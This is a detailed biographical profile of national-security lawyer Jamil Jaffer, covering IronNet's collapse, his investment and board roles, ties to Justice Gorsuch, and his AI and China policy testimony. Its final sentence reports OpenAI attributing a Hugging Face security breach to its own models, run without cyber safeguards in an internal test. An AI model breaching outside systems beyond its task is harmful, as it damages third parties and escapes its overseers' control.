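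IronNet never made a profit. On 29 September 2023 it closed and dismissed its remaining 104 employees. "Simply put, the company ran out of money," its president, Cameron Pforr, wrote in court papers. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Cybersecurity Company Founded by Ex-NSA Director Files for Bankruptcy* lists several causes, including late payments from foreign governments, trouble completing new contracts and a shareholder lawsuit. Amazon Web Services had also cut off the company's cloud computing, even though Alexander sat on Amazon's board.

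IronNet at first expected to liquidate under Chapter 7. Two bidders then offered to fund a Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which allows a company to keep operating while it reorganizes or finds a buyer. IronNet filed on 12 October 2023 with $77,000 in assets and $33.8 million in debts, according to Bloomberg Law's *IronNet, Cyber Firm Once Run by Ex-Spy Chief, Files Bankruptcy* (2023). A loan of up to $10 million from ITC Global, a networking company, let IronNet restore its cloud services and rehire staff.

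IronNet left bankruptcy in February 2024 as a private company. Its secured lenders exchanged their debt for nearly 90% of the shares, and the plan provided up to $15 million in new financing, according to *IronNet Emerges From Chapter 11* by Paul, Weiss, the law firm that represented the lenders.

Some later accounts wrongly suggest that the company had disappeared. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in October 2024 that it seemed "gone for good" (Schneier (2024), in *IronNet Has Shut Down*). A reader replied by citing a Newsweek interview in which the investor André Pienaar said IronNet had kept all its customers. Pienaar had an interest in saying so, but the trade press also reported that month that IronNet still had about 80 employees.

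### The AP investigation and the shareholder suit

The Associated Press (AP) published its investigation of IronNet on 4 October 2024, according to SecurityWeek. Former employees, analysts and national security experts told AP that IronNet had failed partly because of questionable business practices and poor products. They also said that some of the company's associations could have left it open to interference by the Kremlin. Their statements do not establish that any interference happened.

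The harshest critic, former IronNet vice president Mark Berly, said he was "honestly ashamed" to have been an executive there. He compared the culture at the top to that of Theranos, the blood-testing company known for fraud. Other former employees were less critical. They said IronNet had hired good engineers whose products showed promise, but executives did not spend enough time or money developing them. The analyst Richard Stiennon said pooling customers' threat data was not a unique idea and the main attraction was Alexander's "aura". Alexander did not respond to AP's requests for comment.

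In the shareholder suit, filed in April 2022, investors accused the company, Alexander, Welch and the chief financial officer, James Gerber, of inflating the share price with misleading statements about expected revenue. They also objected to Alexander's sale of more than $5 million of stock in October and November 2021, before the company cut its forecast. The Intercept reported that he had sold over 85% of his stock, while AP described the sales as a small amount of his shares. The two outlets may have counted his holdings differently.

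The defendants agreed to settle for $6.6 million, about 15% of the investors' estimated losses, according to Novinson (2024), in *IronNet Settles Securities Fraud Class Action Suit for $6.6M*. The settlement doesn't establish fraud, and the defendants denied all wrongdoing, saying they had acted in good faith and were settling to avoid further expense. The investors' lawyers acknowledged that it would be hard to prove the executives knew their forecasts were false. The court scheduled a hearing for 30 July 2025 on whether to approve the settlement, according to a notice from the investors' lawyers, Bernstein Liebhard (2025).

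Jaffer was not a defendant, and neither The Intercept's report nor the passages of AP's story quoted elsewhere name him. He reported to two of the defendants and says in his CV that he worked on the registration document for the merger. But the suit covered people who bought shares between 14 September and 15 December 2021, after the merger, and concerned later statements about revenue. No published evidence shows that he prepared the forecasts or made the statements at issue.

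### When he left

Most of Jaffer's biographies give 2021 as the end of his time at IronNet. He describes looking for acquisitions after the August merger, so he was still there then. In summer 2023, Scalia Law School's *Scalia Law Faculty Offer Expertise on Supreme Court’s Final Term Decisions* still listed him as a senior vice president, but a National Security Institute biography that he gave Congress that May lists the job as a former one and him as a member of IronNet's advisory board.

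Jaffer's CV lists his executive job at IronNet as ending in 2021 and his time on its advisory board as 2022 to 2023, so the law school probably used an old biography. Advisory boards generally have no authority over a company's decisions. The CV does not give the month he left the board, so he may have left before or after IronNet closed in September 2023.

### Paladin Capital and other companies

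In January 2023 Jaffer became a venture partner at Paladin Capital Group, a Washington investment firm founded in 2001. He also joined its strategic advisory group. Venture partners help a firm find, evaluate and advise companies, often part-time and without being full partners. Paladin invests in cybersecurity and other advanced technology that it expects both businesses and governments to buy. It had backed more than 60 companies since 2008, according to Paladin Capital Group's *National Security Expert Jamil N. Jaffer Joins Paladin Capital as Venture Partner*.

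Jaffer's current title at Paladin is unclear. An August 2026 copy of the firm's profile of him has "Venture Partner and Strategic Advisor" under his name, but the text calls him chief strategy officer and describes his work in much the same words as earlier biographies. Paladin may have promoted him and updated only part of the page.

He has several other business posts. The table combines the dates in his CV with the posts in Paladin's profile.

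| Company | Business | Jaffer's role | Listed in August 2026 profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| RangeForce | Cybersecurity training | Director from 2023 | Yes |
| Tozny | Digital identity | Director from 2022 | Yes |
| Steg.AI | Digital watermarking | Board observer from 2024 | No |
| U.S. Strategic Metals | Cobalt production | Advisory board from 2022 | Yes |
| Constella Intelligence | Monitoring the dark web for threats | Advisory board from 2017 | Yes |
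| Beacon Global Strategies | Advice on security and technology policy | Adviser from 2016 | Yes |
| Duco | Connecting companies with outside experts | Adviser from 2017 | No |
| Trigraph Caveat Capital | Private investment | Founder and managing director from 2022 | Yes |

Some of these roles may be part of his work for Paladin, since he says he sits on the boards of companies it has invested in, but he does not name the companies. He joined Tozny's board before he joined Paladin. His CV lists his advisory role at Amber, a San Francisco company, as ending in 2020, but Paladin's announcement and the biography supplied to Congress still listed it in 2023.

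### The Cyber Safety Review Board

On 6 May 2024 the Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency, CISA, announced Jaffer as one of four new members of the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board dated from 2022 and consisted of officials and private experts. It could recommend improvements but could not compel companies to provide evidence. CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) Members* gives the board's size as 15.

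Before Jaffer joined, the board had published its three reports, on a flaw in the widely used software Log4j, the hacking group Lapsus$, and a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service. In late 2024 it began to examine Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies. The Trump administration dismissed the members in January 2025, before they had published any findings on the campaign. The encyclopedia article *Cyber Safety Review Board* cites a 22 January news report with a headline quoting a description of the decision as "horribly shortsighted". The department ended the memberships of all its advisory committees at the same time, so the dismissal did not single out Jaffer. CISA still listed him as a member in December 2024, and he presumably lost his seat with the others.

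Paladin welcomed Jaffer's appointment to the Cyber Safety Review Board and called him the board's only institutional venture capital investor (Paladin Capital Group's *Jamil Jaffer Joins DHS and CISA’s Cyber Safety Review Board*, 2024). Paladin's founder, Michael Steed, argued that the board brought government and business together to protect critical infrastructure. CISA's director, Jen Easterly, said the new members' expertise would help the board improve cybersecurity (Industrial Cyber's *DHS, CISA announce changes to Cyber Safety Review Board membership*). Private companies run most of the systems that hackers attack, so a board made up only of officials would lack much of the relevant knowledge.

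Jaffer's appointment to the board raises a possible conflict of interest, because members can learn early which defences failed and their recommendations can increase demand for particular products. Paladin's own publicity gives some reason for concern. When Jaffer joined the firm, Steed said hiring him "furthers Paladin's information advantage" in choosing investments, including investments in products for government customers. He said this more than a year before the board appointment, and no source accuses Jaffer of using the board's information for business.

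Other members, including employees of Google and the security companies SentinelOne and Red Canary, also had commercial interests. A Google employee can step aside from a review that involves Google or a close competitor, but that rule is harder to apply to an investor whose firm has stakes in dozens of security companies, any of which might benefit from a recommendation.

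## The National Security Institute, its courses and his work on AI policy

Jaffer was still an executive at IronNet when the Antonin Scalia Law School (2017) announced the creation of the National Security Institute (NSI) on 14 February 2017. He was also an adjunct professor at the law school, usually a part-time post, and headed its National Security Law & Policy Program. The announcement covers his government jobs and his clerkship with Gorsuch, by then a Supreme Court nominee, but omits IronNet.

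### What NSI does

NSI's stated purpose was to bring together security experts and policymakers to find practical answers to hard legal and policy questions. It planned to write for senior officials in the White House, the departments and Congress, starting from "a realistic assessment of the threats" to the country. The dean, Henry Butler, said the institute would bring "much needed balance" to public debate. Jaffer promised to work with policymakers from across the political spectrum, but the first goal he mentioned, "maintaining highly effective and fully lawful foreign intelligence surveillance capabilities", presupposes that the surveillance should continue.

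On 7 March the National Security Institute (2017) announced an advisory board of nearly two dozen people. It highlighted former attorney general Michael Mukasey, former CIA director Michael Hayden, Keith Alexander, Mike Rogers and Matt Olsen. The last three had roles at IronNet at some point, and Jaffer had published a book chapter with Hayden in 2015, so at least four of the five already knew him well.

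The National Security Institute added more than thirty visiting fellows in October, according to its *NSI Announces Inaugural Class of Visiting Fellows* (2017). They included former officials, senior lawyers for congressional committees, and founders of technology companies, such as Dmitri Alperovitch of the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike.

Jaffer has since become an assistant professor of law. He also directs the school's LL.M. in Cyber, Intelligence, and National Security, a master's degree usually taken after a first law degree.

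He also runs NSI's Cyber and Tech Center. *Powering American Innovation* (2025), NSI's brochure for the centre, describes two advisory councils, one of technology executives and investors and the other of companies' senior security officers. The centre briefs members of Congress, publishes short policy papers and holds events, some off the record. It tells potential supporters that it differs from other organizations because "we take strong positions" on keeping America's technological lead. One of its themes is "collective cyber defense", the idea that IronNet had tried to sell. People from OpenAI, Microsoft and the cloud computing company CoreWeave have spoken at its events, and its podcast has had guests from Nvidia, Google and Paladin.

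In autumn 2025 the centre opened a cybersecurity and AI clinic with Howard University's business school. Students take a year-long course for credit and give free advice on cybersecurity and AI risks to schools, health clinics, small businesses and local governments. They need no previous experience and receive stipends. The clinic is the best documented AI teaching at NSI, although the brochure does not name its teachers. CISAC's biography of Jaffer does not give the titles of his own AI classes.

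Neither the brochure, which includes an appeal for support, nor the 2017 announcements identify NSI's funders. The omission matters because Jaffer has used NSI papers to argue against new rules for large technology companies, and some companies with a stake in technology policy send speakers to NSI events.

More is known about the law school's funding. Eder and Becker (2023) reported in The New York Times that donors gave $30 million in 2016 in a deal to rename the school after Justice Antonin Scalia, with $10 million from the Charles Koch Foundation and the rest from an anonymous donor. They named two research centres the money would help support, neither of them NSI.

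### The summer courses with Justice Gorsuch

In summer 2022, 24 law students spent two weeks in Padua, Italy, taking classes from Gorsuch and Jaffer, according to George Mason University's *24 students, a Supreme Court Justice, and national security experts walk into*. Gorsuch taught the constitutional separation of powers among Congress, the president and the courts. Jaffer taught a companion class on how the three branches clash over national security, which he had seen while working in both the White House and Congress.

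Guests that year included the federal judges Jeffrey Sutton and Joan Larsen and former NSA deputy director Richard Ledgett. One student, a Marine Corps major, said he had learned about conflicts between the branches that had affected operations he took part in.

Jaffer said he had led these trips with Supreme Court justices for five years, three of them in Padua. In the other two years, according to the Times, Gorsuch taught at an American resort in 2020, during the pandemic, and in Iceland in 2021.

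In the same article, Jaffer said he wanted students from any background to see that they could work in national security, and offered himself as an example. "My parents grew up in Tanzania," he said. "I'm Muslim. But I worked in national security in the Bush administration."

### What the university's emails show

Eder and Becker drew on thousands of internal university emails. Some came from their own public-records request, and an activist group, UnKoch My Campus, had obtained others years earlier. The emails show that the law school saw Supreme Court justices as a way to raise its ranking and attract donors, and that Jaffer helped recruit the justices.

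Jaffer was one of the confidants Gorsuch gathered to lobby for his nomination to the court and plan for his confirmation. Jaffer later testified as a character witness.

After Gorsuch's confirmation, Jaffer helped him and his wife, Louise, look for a home near Washington. He met an estate agent, toured at least one equestrian estate in Virginia and sent the couple an aerial video of it. Louise Gorsuch thanked him, and the justice asked him to arrange a tour for her. That year Jaffer took leave from the law school to clerk for Gorsuch and began recruiting the justice to teach.

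In September 2017, two months after the clerkship ended, Jaffer asked Gorsuch for comments on a draft proposal for the Italian course. The draft explained why the school wanted Gorsuch, noting that he held Scalia's old seat. A confidential school memo that autumn called a strong relationship with Gorsuch a potentially "game-changing opportunity". Jaffer and a colleague arranged to visit Justice Brett Kavanaugh at the court after his confirmation in 2018. In January 2019 Butler offered Kavanaugh a contract on the same terms as Gorsuch's.

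Gorsuch earned close to the legal limit on such outside income, roughly $30,000 in recent years, for teaching a course of up to two weeks. For the first Padua course, the school housed him and his family in an antique-filled apartment, and an email to his staff quoted $3,771 for airfare. The school reimbursed him $5,250 for lodging in Iceland. A draft handbook for Padua scheduled his teaching only in the mornings and left time for excursions.

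Amanda Frost, a legal ethics specialist at the University of Virginia's law school, found such arrangements troubling and told the Times that some sounded like "all-expenses-paid vacations, with a little teaching thrown in". Jaffer replied that learning from Gorsuch was a "terrific opportunity" for students. He said he had been glad to give his own time to the house search, "as I would for any friend". Ken Randall, the dean in 2023, said that students' education was "undoubtedly enhanced" when justices taught or visited.

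Jaffer and Randall defended the value of the teaching, and the students' comments support them, but neither addressed Frost's complaint about the comfort and cost of the trips. The rules partly favour the school, because judges may earn money from teaching, which their code of conduct encourages. Judges must report such trips but not what the flights, hotels and meals cost. Other law schools, including Tulane's and Notre Dame's, have also sent justices abroad. According to TaxProf Blog's *How Scalia Law School Became A Key Friend Of The Court*, Josh Blackman, a professor at South Texas College of Law, called summer programmes abroad "boondoggles to attract elite faculty" and considered this common knowledge among academics.

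Gorsuch's use of court staff to help with his teaching is harder to defend. The justices say they follow an advisory opinion that court staff should not help judges with paid outside work, but his staff set up an online forum for his students and submitted their grades.

Helping a friend find a house is ordinary, but within a few months Jaffer was Gorsuch's friend, his clerk and a recruiter for a school that stood to gain from hiring him. The emails do not show that Jaffer broke any rule, but they make it difficult to separate the personal favours from the school's interests.

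### Testimony to Congress

The National Security Institute's *Congressional Testimony* lists 15 appearances by Jaffer before congressional committees and one related commission from 2016 to May 2026. The six before 2023 covered cyber threats to small businesses, the Gorsuch nomination, surveillance law, cybercrime during the pandemic, a proposed national cyber director and the closure of the Guantánamo Bay prison. He has testified more often since then, mostly about China and cybersecurity. The table also includes one appearance before a federal agency.

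| Date | Body | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 10 May 2023 | House Rules Committee | China's economic coercion |
| 19 October 2023 | Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe | Israel and Ukraine |
| 29 November 2023 | House Oversight Committee | Security of software the government buys |
| 18 January 2024 | Senate Banking Committee | Competing with China in emerging technology |
| 11 July 2024 | Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | AI in counterterrorism |
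| 19 September 2024 | House Select Committee on China | China's use of law to silence critics |
| 24 September 2024 | Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee | Authoritarian governments and cyberspace |
| 30 April 2025 | House Energy and Commerce subcommittee | Security of telecommunications networks |
| 2 December 2025 | Senate Commerce subcommittee | Defending communications networks |
| 20 May 2026 | House Intelligence Committee | Intelligence reform since the 9/11 attacks |

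NSI's full list is a poor measure of the institute's own influence. It includes testimony by fellows and advisers, many of whom have other employers, and some of that testimony predates NSI, such as Alexander's first listed appearance in 2015.

### His positions on AI task forces and boards

Jaffer spent five years on the AI task force at the Center for a New American Security, according to CISAC's biography. He also belonged to the think tank's Digital Freedom Forum from 2019 to 2022. The biography does not describe his contribution to either group, and it gives no results from the Virginia governor's AI task force.

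The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank that works on technology policy, lists Jaffer as a board member in a profile that repeats his National Security Institute biography. The institute's *AI on the Battlefield* summarises a panel he moderated, which included the foundation's chief economist, Samuel Hammond. The other panellists came from OpenAI, the defence software company Palantir and a policy consultancy. They discussed whether AI developers should be able to restrict how the government uses their systems once it has deployed them. The summary does not include Jaffer's own answer.

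### Technology companies and competition with China

His own views are clearest in a paper that NSI published in July 2023 and in his January 2024 testimony to the Senate Banking Committee. He made the same argument in both, taking much of the testimony directly from the paper and adding a section on AI.

In *Addressing the National Security Threat of Chinese Technological Innovation*, Jaffer (2023) argued that the country that leads in technologies such as AI and quantum computing will probably win the wider contest between the United States and China. He wrote that China first built its technology industry on stolen American designs and cheap manufacturing, and is now producing its own innovations. It also supports its companies with subsidies and cheap loans. He wanted the US government to pay for more basic research and give companies tax incentives to invest in AI, chips and computing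 infrastructure.

He also warned Congress against antitrust bills aimed at a handful of large technology companies. He pointed out that private companies pay for 70% of American research and development, and that seven of the ten biggest spenders were technology companies. He thought existing antitrust law could deal with real abuses, and that forcing American companies to open their hardware and software to foreign competitors would create security risks. He considered it good that the United States was "behind" Europe on regulation.

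The spending figures show that large technology companies matter to American research, but not that the antitrust bills would have reduced that research. A dominant company can also hold back research by keeping out inventive rivals. Jaffer's claim that regulation has caused Europe's economy to lag has a similar weakness, since Europe and the United States differ in many other ways.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, challenged the common assumption that China would make good use of AI. In 2023, he questioned before a Senate committee how well China was adopting other digital technologies at scale, Delaney reported in the South China Morning Post. A country can produce inventions and still be slow to spread them through its economy, so if Ding is right, the number of Chinese breakthroughs is a poor guide to which country is ahead in AI.

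### Regulating AI

In *National Security Challenges*, Jaffer (2024) told the Senate Banking Committee on 18 January 2024 that the government should encourage voluntary standards for AI before considering traditional regulation. Companies, inventors and investors would write the standards, because they are closest to the technology. Congress could then offer "safe harbors", which protect companies from legal liability if they follow an agreed standard. Regulation might follow if there was a good reason, such as a demonstrable market failure.

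His main reason was that early regulation could "crush innovation" and deprive society of AI's benefits. He criticized the European Union's AI Act for this and suggested that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI would also impose burdens. He cited as a model a voluntary cybersecurity framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency.

Jaffer gave little space to the dangers of AI. He wrote that key claims about its potential for harm were "so overwrought and lacking in substance as to undermine their own credibility", or had proved inaccurate. His example of an overwrought claim was a May 2023 statement by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, and many others, which called for making the risk of human extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement is one sentence long and gives no supporting argument, but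 Jaffer did not discuss the reasons its signatories had given elsewhere or explain why he thought the risk was small. His example of an inaccurate claim, a false story about a military drone that tried to kill its operator, has no bearing on whether Hinton is right.

The disagreement also affects his policy. Waiting for a demonstrable failure is sensible when a mistake is easy to correct, but it would be a bad rule for an irreversible disaster.

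Other critics share Jaffer's goals but doubt that rules and innovation conflict. In June 2025 Jessica Ji, Vikram Venkatram and Mina Narayanan of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology opposed a Senate proposal to ban state AI regulation for ten years. They warned that the ban would weaken both American innovation and national security (*States are regulating AI when Congress won't. Don't take away their power*, 2025). They were not replying to Jaffer, and his 2024 testimony did not discuss state laws.

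### Investment in China and chip exports

In the same testimony, Jaffer argued that the United States should deprive the Chinese Communist Party of foreign capital. He cited research that found American investors took part in 17% of investment deals in Chinese AI companies from 2015 to 2021. But he wanted to start by encouraging investors and companies to withdraw voluntarily, then offer further tax and research incentives if that failed. He reasoned that if the government forced businesses to act against their financial interests, they would look for ways around the rules.

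The evidence on investment raises a problem for this approach, because it shows what investors did when they were free to choose. Jaffer accepted that the government might need to ban some investments and exports in areas such as AI and semiconductors, and asked for clear rules if it did. He also wanted stricter limits on strategic Chinese investment in the United States. As a venture partner at Paladin, he had a possible financial interest in incentives for emerging technology. He disclosed that job in the testimony's first footnote and said he was speaking only for himself.

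Alperovitch, one of NSI's original visiting fellows, has put much more weight on restrictions. In testimony to the House Select Committee on China on 16 April 2026, he argued that computing power was "the binding constraint" in the AI race, ahead of talent, data and money. He told the committee to "hold the line on export controls" and close loopholes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026). He said selling China the best AI chips was like selling rockets to the Soviets during the race to the moon.

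Jaffer and Alperovitch spoke more than two years apart, and they differ mainly over what to try first. Jaffer had described existing limits on semiconductor technology as part of the American response, and he thought that response needed to go further. He did not say in his testimony whether he would tighten the controls on chips. Alperovitch's approach suits advanced chips better, because few companies can make them and sellers who profit from them have little reason to hold back.

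He returned to the subject in July 2026 on a Center for the National Interest podcast, *The Cost of Second Place in the AI Race (w/ Jamil Jaffer)*. In the introduction, the host asked what the consequences of losing the race would be and why American companies use Chinese models to defend their own systems. Jaffer also discussed a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After the recording, OpenAI attributed the breach to its own models, which it had been running without their cyber safeguards for an internal test.
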